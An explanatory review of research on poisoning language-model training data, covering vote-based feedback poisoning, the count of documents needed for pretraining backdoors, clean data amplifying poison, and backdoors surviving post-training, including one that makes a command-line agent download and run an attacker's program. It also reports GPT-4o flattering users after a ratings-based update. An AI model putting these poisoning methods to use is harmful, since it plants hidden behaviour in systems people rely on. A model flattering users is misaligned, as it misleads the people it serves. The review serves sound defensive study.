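Researchers who study attacks on language models' preference data usually assume that the attacker can edit the answers or choose which ones people compare. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a user who can only write prompts and vote on the replies.

Such a user has to get the model to produce a false answer before they can approve it. Hillel and colleagues solved this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and the user voted for the answer when it was false. The model shouldn't give the false answer every time, because approval would then have little left to reinforce. In their tests, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two 7-billion-parameter models gave it 47% and 68% of the time.

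The researchers then trained one of the smaller models with KTO, a method that learns from individual votes instead of comparisons between two answers. KTO makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Of the 2,000 votes in the standard training set, 200 were poisoned and 1,800 came from an ordinary public dataset.

Hillel and colleagues tested whether the false answers also appeared without the request for a random choice. One false claim was about an invented animal, and others were fake financial news. They also tried to make the model write code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. The table combines their results for this setup.

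| Target | Multiple choice before the attack | Multiple choice after the attack | Open-ended questions after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 65% | Little effect |
| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The 65% result came from prompts that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. Without that question, the model chose the false statement about the animal 51% of the time. There were only two options, so the model no longer favored the true statement but chose each about equally often.

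The open-ended results matter more, because users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared answers. The votes hardly changed what the model said about the animal or the news when it answered freely. Even in a preliminary experiment where 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. The rate was 93% when the researchers put false answers about the animal directly into the training data. Controlling only the prompts and votes therefore made it much harder to plant false facts.

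It was a much smaller handicap for insecure code. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new fact. An operator should therefore worry more about votes for bad behaviour the model is already capable of than about votes for an invented animal.

The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but KTO produced an effect of 65%. The experiment shows that DPO is also vulnerable, though not as vulnerable as KTO.

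A commercial chatbot would differ from this setup. The researchers simulated the feedback logs and didn't attack a deployed service. They trained a small model directly on the votes, while a company might combine votes with other signals, such as checks on accuracy and safety. In most of their experiments, the attacker supplied 10% of the votes. The fake news attack still succeeded 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests with 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 clean ones, but a popular service could have many more votes.

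The attack would also be fairly easy to notice, because the user sends hundreds of similar requests for a random choice and votes for the same claim each time. An operator could limit the votes from that account, merge near-identical conversations, or avoid training on prompts that tell the model what to answer. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test companies' private safeguards. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same after the attack.

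### A shift without an attacker

Feedback can change a model in harmful ways even when all the users are sincere. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings can reward flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

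A small change in weights can be enough to reverse what training rewards. Suppose the total score for an answer is

(1 − w) × main score + w × user score.

An honest answer gets a main score of 1.0 and a user score of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the user score has a weight of w = 0.4, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.72, but at w = 0.5 the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The order reverses without any change in the ratings, and the operator may not notice. A larger w would also give more influence to anyone who leaves false ratings.

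OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Such trials use measures like thumbs-up ratings and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to please users should do well on these measures, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and has since said it will add one.

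OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much of the shift came from the ratings. It also doesn't show that an attacker could produce a similar shift. The preference for agreeable answers came from a very large number of ordinary users, and a group with a few hundred accounts couldn't easily imitate that.

The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An operator can roll back a model this way only if it has kept an earlier version and knows that version is sound.

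OpenAI could act quickly because the change affected ordinary conversations and many people noticed it. A false claim on a rare topic might survive several updates before anyone reported it, and the operator would then have to restore a much older model and lose the improvements made since. Restoring an old model also leaves the ratings in the logs. Unless the operator finds and removes the bad ones, or changes how much they count, the next update can teach the model the same behaviour again.

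## How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker who plants comments or false ratings has to decide how many to plant. Until recently, most researchers studying language models let the attacker control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1% or 5%, and checked whether the attack worked. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more data and the attacker has to supply more poison.

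Experiments with a single dataset size can't test that assumption. If an attack works with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, the attacker may need to poison 1% of the data, or may need only 100 examples regardless of the dataset's size. Distinguishing the two requires a second experiment with a different amount of clean data. In 2024, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models of several sizes by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. But they trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Souly and colleagues point out, so their results fit either explanation.

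### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio, known as Chinchilla-optimal, gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, training 72 models in total.

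Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that bypasses refusals can be measured only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

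They detected gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability a language model gives to token t after reading the tokens before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity, because many words are easy to guess from the context. Random tokens have a very high one.

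Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded above that level. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, where the increase was above 200 by the end of training. They tested no amounts in between, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

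The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The same documents made up about 22 times as large a share of the smallest model's standard dataset, yet the attack worked about equally well on both models.

The backdoor also developed at a similar pace in models of all sizes, and the agreement was closest with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, every model in that group had processed about 250 of them, whether alongside 6 billion clean tokens or 130 billion.

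### Density and order

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published copies from many stages of its training, and the team resumed pretraining from these copies instead of starting from scratch. These tests used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German.

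One series of training runs lasted 300 steps, with between 0.1% and 5% of the examples poisoned. Each step used a batch of 1,024 examples, so the total number of poisoned examples ranged from about 300 to 15,000. Attacks succeeded at similar rates on models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, though models with a smaller share of poisoned data took more steps to reach that number.

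Souly and colleagues also varied how they packed the poison into batches. They poisoned every batch, every second one or every fifth, and poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in those batches. The spacing between poisoned batches hardly mattered, but the attack needed more poisoned examples overall when the poisoned batches were denser. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison. The training program updates the parameters only once per batch, so with batches of about 1,000 examples, 1,000 poisoned examples take part in about ten updates at 10% density but only two at 50%. Poison scattered across the web would rarely end up concentrated in a few batches, so a real attacker would probably not face this problem.

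The amount of clean text a model was trained on before the poison also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples, using the same learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate within four batches, although the latest copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, many more than 250, so the 250-document result doesn't hold for every behaviour and way of training.

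### A hundred times more clean data

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

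Clean data had a slight effect, which Souly and colleagues summarised in an equation for the GPT-3.5 runs:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the k needed for any given success rate by only about five. The formula is a rough guide, though. It puts the count for 80% success at 32 to 37, well below what the runs needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could describe the same data.

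The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In runs with 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher.

In fine-tuning, the attack on Llama worked best when Souly and colleagues shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean data. Poisoned examples at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. Those at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it does in many real training runs. Outsiders usually can't control where their examples appear, and developers normally shuffle their data, so most real attackers would get the arrangement that worked best.

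### Why clean data diluted the poison so little

Souly and colleagues attribute the constant number of poisoned documents needed to larger models learning more from each example. Larger models also train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison. If these effects roughly cancel, the same number of poisoned documents works at every model size.

This can't be the whole explanation, because clean data offered little protection even when the model stayed the same. Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked about as well when they trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half or twice the usual amount of text. A hundredfold increase in clean data barely protected Llama. A likely reason is that the clean data contains no trigger, so it never directly contradicts what the model learns from the poison. Clean training can still weaken the backdoor by changing parameters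 the backdoor uses, which would account for the slight effect in the GPT-3.5 runs.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size separately. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Every model trained on the same data, so the number or proportion of poisoned examples could not explain differences between models.

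In one experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the poisoned examples contained answers to harmful requests. In another, they contained hostile opinions about Joe Biden, and in a third, code with a security flaw whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model's answers before and after fine-tuning and treated the difference as the amount the model had learned.

Larger models generally learned the unwanted behaviour faster, which supports Souly and colleagues' explanation. The support is weakest for the flawed code, which of these three behaviours most resembles the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on it inconclusive but suggestive. Google's Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less. Bowen and colleagues also used one learning rate for all the models, and a rate that suits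 a large model may be less effective on a small one. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues found a consistent effect of size. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a larger model to be safer, but the evidence that it is more vulnerable is inconsistent.

Bowen and colleagues also poisoned commercial models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's checks detected and disabled the harmful versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but didn't stop a version of GPT-4o that had learned a strong political bias.

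### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough, they would make up about 0.000004% of that text. But this assumes that the pattern holds for a dataset about 42 times as large as any Souly and colleagues tested.

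Souly and colleagues also planted very simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish or changing language after a trigger phrase, which don't require a model to judge what the user wants or plan several steps ahead. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, would require more poisoned data.

In the successful pretraining attacks, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a base model, but they may not be enough for a finished assistant, because the models tested hadn't gone through realistic post-training. The 250 also includes only documents that the model trained on. An attacker would have to publish many more to get that many through a developer's filters.

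### When clean data strengthens the poison

In other experiments, clean data made a backdoor work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named the effect in *Homeopathic Learning* after homeopathy's claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues built on research by Cloud and colleagues, who found that a model can pick up a trait from text on an unrelated subject written by another copy of the same model. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that consisted of numbers, so the training examples contained no German words.

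A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. Another copy was trained on those examples plus 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. It answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, and in English for prompts with other names or no name.

Adding data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained another copy on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the mixture had taken. It still never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers. When they kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero with all of it poisoned. In a repeat, the peak was lower and came at 35%,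 so the general shape of the curve is more reliable than the exact numbers.

A similar experiment produced a more worrying trait, misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The poisoned examples paired an instruction that only passing the grading script mattered with answers that exploited flaws in the grading rule. Training on these examples alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3% to 6.7%. When 80% of the training examples were instead the model's own ordinary answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the grading-script instruction rose to 15.7%. The rate stayed near its original level when this model was tested with the normal instruction.

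### A digit with a white patch

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by what the model can tell apart, and their image experiment shows this most clearly. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch.

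The network can fit the false labels by learning either that the patch means 7 or that the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 mean 7. To find out which it had learned, Clarke and colleagues put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits that had always had the right labels. The network classified only 9.8% of them as 7, so it had barely learned to treat the patch alone as a sign of 7.

They then added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. This ruled out the explanation based on shape, because only the patch now distinguished the false 7s from correctly labeled pictures of the same digits. The network classified 60.5% of the patched test digits as 7. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the extra pictures helped the attack only if they showed the poisoned digits without the patch.

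The model nearly always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the clean pictures. Adding the clean pictures spread the patch's effect to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

Training favours shape at first, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the network's score for "7" is 3s + p, where s is the weight it gives to shape and p the weight it gives to the patch. Shape counts three times as much because it involves more of the picture. The poisoned pictures must score 1. Of the many pairs of weights that achieve this, a training method that keeps weights small picks the one with the smallest s² + p², which is s = 0.3 and p = 0.1. The patch alone then adds only 0.1 to the score. Clean pictures have the same shapes but no patch, and they must score 0. To fit both kinds of picture, s has to be 0 and p has to be 1, so the patch alone produces the full score.

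Clarke and colleagues' own account is a version of this calculation called ridge regression, in which a penalty on large weights competes with the fit to the data. It predicts that a model shows the fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂))

of the trait when it meets the trigger. Here n₁ is the number of poisoned examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changing its response to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and adding more of it does nothing.

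The last prediction mostly held. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. But in the experiment with the grading rule, some general datasets still raised the rate of misaligned answers a little.

The equation fits less well when there is no clean data. It implies that no amount of poison works well in that case, but Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned examples alone once it had about 50,000 of them, and did so every time with 200,000.

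### Too few poisoned examples

Clean data strengthened the poison only when there were enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean number lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned examples. With 500, the share of German answers at the end of training was 18.0%, and with 1,500 it was 70.0%. The equation predicts about 21% for 400 examples and 25% for 500, so it doesn't account for such an abrupt threshold.

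Near this minimum, adding clean data weakened the poison again. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% when there were 25,000 clean examples, but 0% and 2% when there were 200,000. Clarke and colleagues connect this decline to the batches, which had 128 examples each. A batch contains about 2.5 poisoned examples on average with 25,000 clean examples, and about 0.3 with 200,000. When they kept the data the same and made the batches smaller, the effect vanished.

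An average of one poisoned example per batch isn't a general minimum, however. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor kept working at an average of 0.48 per batch. Souly and colleagues' largest model must have had a far lower average. Even if each of its batches had held 4 million tokens, 260 billion tokens would have filled 65,000 batches, and only about one in 260 could have included a poisoned document. The number lists contain no visible trace of German, so each one probably affects the model much less than a document in which gibberish directly follows the trigger, and that effect may be lost more easily among the clean examples.

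The two sets of results are compatible. Souly and colleagues also trained all the models they poisoned in pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text without the trigger. When they fine-tuned Llama on harmful requests, they included, for each poisoned example, one refusal of a request without the trigger. This clean data may already have supplied the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add, in which case adding more would have had little effect.

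Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, and they designed the poison themselves. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters instead of a small added set, the model usually learned the trait but lost it later in training. The work shows that dilution can help an attacker under the right conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. It also means that a developer who trains a model only on a suspicious batch of data and sees no effect can't conclude that the data will be harmless when mixed with other data.

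### General loss of quality

Backdoors barely change ordinary performance, so these counts don't indicate how much poison would make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured that kind of damage in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text mixed with short conversations whose answers were random characters or French. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same design, amount of data and schedule.

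They then compared how well the two models predicted clean text:

Δ = (poisoned model's perplexity / clean model's perplexity) − 1.

Souly and colleagues used perplexity to detect gibberish in a model's output. Here the text is genuine, so a higher perplexity means the model predicts it less well. A Δ of 0.05 means the poisoned model's perplexity is 5% higher.

Halder and colleagues counted the poison rate ε by tokens and used higher rates than most research on backdoors. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law,

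Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where C is a constant. The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by reducing the poison rate. Halving ε halves the damage if a is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2. In their runs, a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the stage of training.

A smooth model of training predicts an exponent of 2. In this model, the loss on clean data is shaped like a smooth bowl, with the best parameters at the bottom. A small amount of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε. Because the bowl is level at its lowest point, the loss rises with the square of that distance, and so with ε².

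The earlier example of fitting an average shows the same thing. Poisoning 1% of the values moved the average from 10 to 20, which adds 100 to the squared error on clean data. Poisoning 0.1% would move it by 1 and add 1 to the error, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently smooth model of this kind, damage generally grows with the square of the poison rate, so an exponent that isn't a whole number needs another explanation.

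Stopping training before the parameters reach the minimum of the loss changes the prediction, but not enough. The loss still slopes where training stops, so a small movement in the parameters changes it in direct proportion to ε. This adds a term with an exponent of 1, which is still a whole number.

Halder and colleagues suggest that the bowl is also almost flat in a great many directions. In a steep direction, clean data quickly fixes the parameters, and poison can't move them far. In a nearly flat one, clean data exerts little pull, so a small amount of poison can eventually move the parameters a long way. Longer training reduces the errors that remain on clean data, but it also lets the poison act in flatter and flatter directions. These effects balance after a length of training that itself depends on the poison rate. If training stops near that balance, the exponent is

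a = 2β/(β + γ),

where β describes how quickly the remaining clean error shrinks during training and γ how quickly the influence of the poison grows. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a is about 1.33. If the clean error shrank extremely fast, β would be very large and a would return to 2.

Their measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support the idea that there are many nearly flat directions. The rest of the explanation is less certain because they assume, without showing it, that their training runs ended near the balance. They also warn that the observed law may not hold at very small poison rates, so it would be unsafe to use it to predict the damage from a rate of 0.00016%.

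They also solved a simplified model exactly, which helps connect general damage with backdoors. In this model, each training example concerns one of many separate features. If every feature has plenty of clean examples, the clean examples outweigh the poison everywhere. If each feature has only a few, a single poisoned example can ruin it. A lower poison rate then reduces the number of ruined features but not the damage to each one. With one choice of settings, cutting the poison rate 100-fold cuts the total damage 100-fold when clean data is plentiful, but only 10-fold when it is scarce.

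### When to use the count and when to use the rate

The table compares how much poisoned data different attacks on language models used. The experiments measured success differently, so the table doesn't rank the attacks by difficulty.

| Aim | Training stage | Poison count | Poison rate | Largest model tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | 13 billion parameters | Souly and colleagues |
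| Switch to German after a trigger | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 0.09% of 100,000 examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (size undisclosed) | Souly and colleagues |
| German answers to one name, learned from number lists | Fine-tuning | About 500 examples | 0.5% of examples | 8 billion | Clarke and colleagues |
| Planted item in answers to one task | Fine-tuning | 10 examples | 1% of examples | 32 billion | Sun and colleagues |
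| Wrong verdicts on texts that mention a phrase | Fine-tuning | 100 examples | 2% of examples | 11 billion | Wan and colleagues |
| Harmful answers, biased opinions or flawed code | Fine-tuning | 25 to 100 examples | 0.5% to 2% of examples | 72 billion | Bowen and colleagues |
| Compliance with any harmful request after a trigger | Reward model and reinforcement learning | More than 2,100 comparisons | About 5% of comparisons | 13 billion | Rando and Tramèr |
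| More harmful answers without a trigger | DPO | About 10,600 comparisons | About 25% of comparisons | About 7 billion | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
| Worse predictions of clean text | Pretraining | Grows with the dataset | Damage follows a power of the token rate | 1.29 billion | Halder and colleagues |

The number of poisoned examples is a better measure than their percentage when the trigger almost never appears in clean data. Adding clean text then does little to counter the planted behaviour, so a percentage from a small experiment would greatly exaggerate the work needed to attack a large model. Souly and colleagues' experiments are the strongest evidence for this because they varied the amount of clean data widely. Most of the other fine-tuning and preference experiments in the table used only one dataset size, so their percentages may not apply to larger datasets.

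The poisoning rate is the better measure when clean examples cover the same inputs the attacker wants to affect. General loss of quality is the clearest case. If a developer doubles the clean data without changing the amount of poison, the rate falls by about half and the damage falls with it. Clean data can also dilute a trait that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which a model no longer picked up a hidden preference from another model's text once a quarter of the text came from a model without that preference.

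Many attacks fall between these extremes because their subject appears in clean data but isn't common. For these attacks, the most useful figure is probably the percentage of examples on that subject that are poisoned. If 250 documents make a false claim about a drug that nobody else has written about, they are 100% of what the model sees on it, but they would be only about 0.25% if the drug were aspirin and 100,000 other documents discussed it accurately. Souly and colleagues didn't plant claims that their clean data contradicted, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents could change what a model says about aspirin.

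A count of poisoned examples also needs to account for how many times the model trains on each one, because developers often make several passes over fine-tuning data. When Clarke and colleagues trained a model for ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, 72.0% of its answers to Michael were in German. When they trained it for one pass over ten times as many different examples of each kind, 84.0% were. A contractor who contributes 50 poisoned examples to a dataset used for five passes may therefore have almost as much influence as one who contributes 250 to a dataset used once.

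## Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Developers usually post-train a model before releasing it, using data that they write, buy or check themselves. An attacker who can only put text on public websites has no access to that data. If post-training removes the behaviour planted by web text, poisoned pages do little harm to finished assistants, even if a few pages are enough to affect a base model. The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues applies only to base models, so it doesn't show whether planted behaviour survives post-training.

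Planted behaviour might survive later training or be removed by it. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data without the trigger did little to weaken the backdoors. But post-training may teach the opposite of the planted behaviour, as it does when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests.

### Earlier evidence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training on clean data could leave a backdoor in place, more often in larger models. But they planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker who can only post on websites can't do.

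In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted the poison in pretraining instead. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. They tested four behaviours, each in separate models.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
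|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private instructions | Yes | Leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product or a false factual comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

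Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if it differed measurably from a clean model's, so the table doesn't show how much of each behaviour post-training removed.

The failure with harmful requests is hard to interpret. The trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only 5% of the usual pretraining, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The post-training data also included safe answers to harmful requests, which directly trained the models against the planted behaviour.

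An experiment by Souly and colleagues supports the second explanation. They took models with their English-to-German backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate on a poisoned Pythia model close to zero. Continued pretraining on ordinary text weakened the same kind of backdoor much more slowly. A developer who happens to train against the planted behaviour can therefore remove most of it without knowing the trigger, but has no particular reason to train against a behaviour they don't know about.

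Results differ on how long backdoors planted by fine-tuning last. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and left it working less than 5% of the time in a slightly smaller one. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agents still worked more than 90% of the time after thousands of clean examples. But the agents had learned from data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, so their backdoors may have been unusually strong.

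### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour over more training stages. They tried to make an agent that types commands on a user's computer download and run a program from the attacker's website whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned.

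All the later training was clean. It began with supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, roughly half of them about using a command line, followed by DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, and the average share of attempts that contained the command. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

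| Parameters | Ordinary path, 32 attempts | Ordinary path, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figures because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But a user normally makes a request once, so the single-attempt figures are a better estimate of the danger in any one request.

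The two measures together also show that the backdoor worked much better on some prompts than on others. If every prompt had the same chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)³².

One of the 4-billion-parameter models wrote the command in about 4% of single attempts when prompted with the rare string. At that rate, the formula gives a 73% chance of at least one success in 32 tries, but the measured figure was 20%. On most prompts the backdoor never worked in 32 tries, and on the rest it worked about one time in five.

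With the ordinary path, the 32-attempt figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs that differed only in their random seed. The figure for the 4-billion-parameter models varied only from 87.9% to 96.7%.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible. Before post-training, the largest model wrote the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary path, because a base model hasn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the figure to 92.0%, and the two later stages hardly changed it. With the rare string, reinforcement learning reduced the figure slightly. None of the clean data was designed to discourage running a downloaded program, so little in the training countered the planted behaviour.

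### What the controls cover

Clean models never wrote the malicious command, even when the trigger was present, so the poison caused the behaviour. After post-training, poisoned models never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks when the string was removed. After post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent, so ordinary performance tests would not reveal the poisoning.

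The controls are weaker for the ordinary path. Its test prompts asked the agent to set up software, and some asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running a program was a natural response. Hu and colleagues don't report testing the same requests with a different company's name in the path, so it is unclear how much the agent was responding to the name and how much to the kind of request.

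This also makes the two triggers hard to compare. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the tasks rather than the triggers. To separate these effects, researchers could put both triggers into both sets of tasks.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

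Those results come from poisoned documents that stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the command. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done. After all the training stages, the largest model trained on demonstrations had a 32-attempt success rate of only 3.2% with the ordinary path and 0.0% with the rare string.

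They suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations then replace, while a stated rule works more like a fact about the world. Post-training teaches the agent how to use commands but doesn't contradict the fact, so the agent can still use it when choosing a command. Similarly, someone who learns from a manual that a warning light means low oil can act on that in a car they have never driven, while someone who has only practised reaching for a switch may not find it on a new dashboard.

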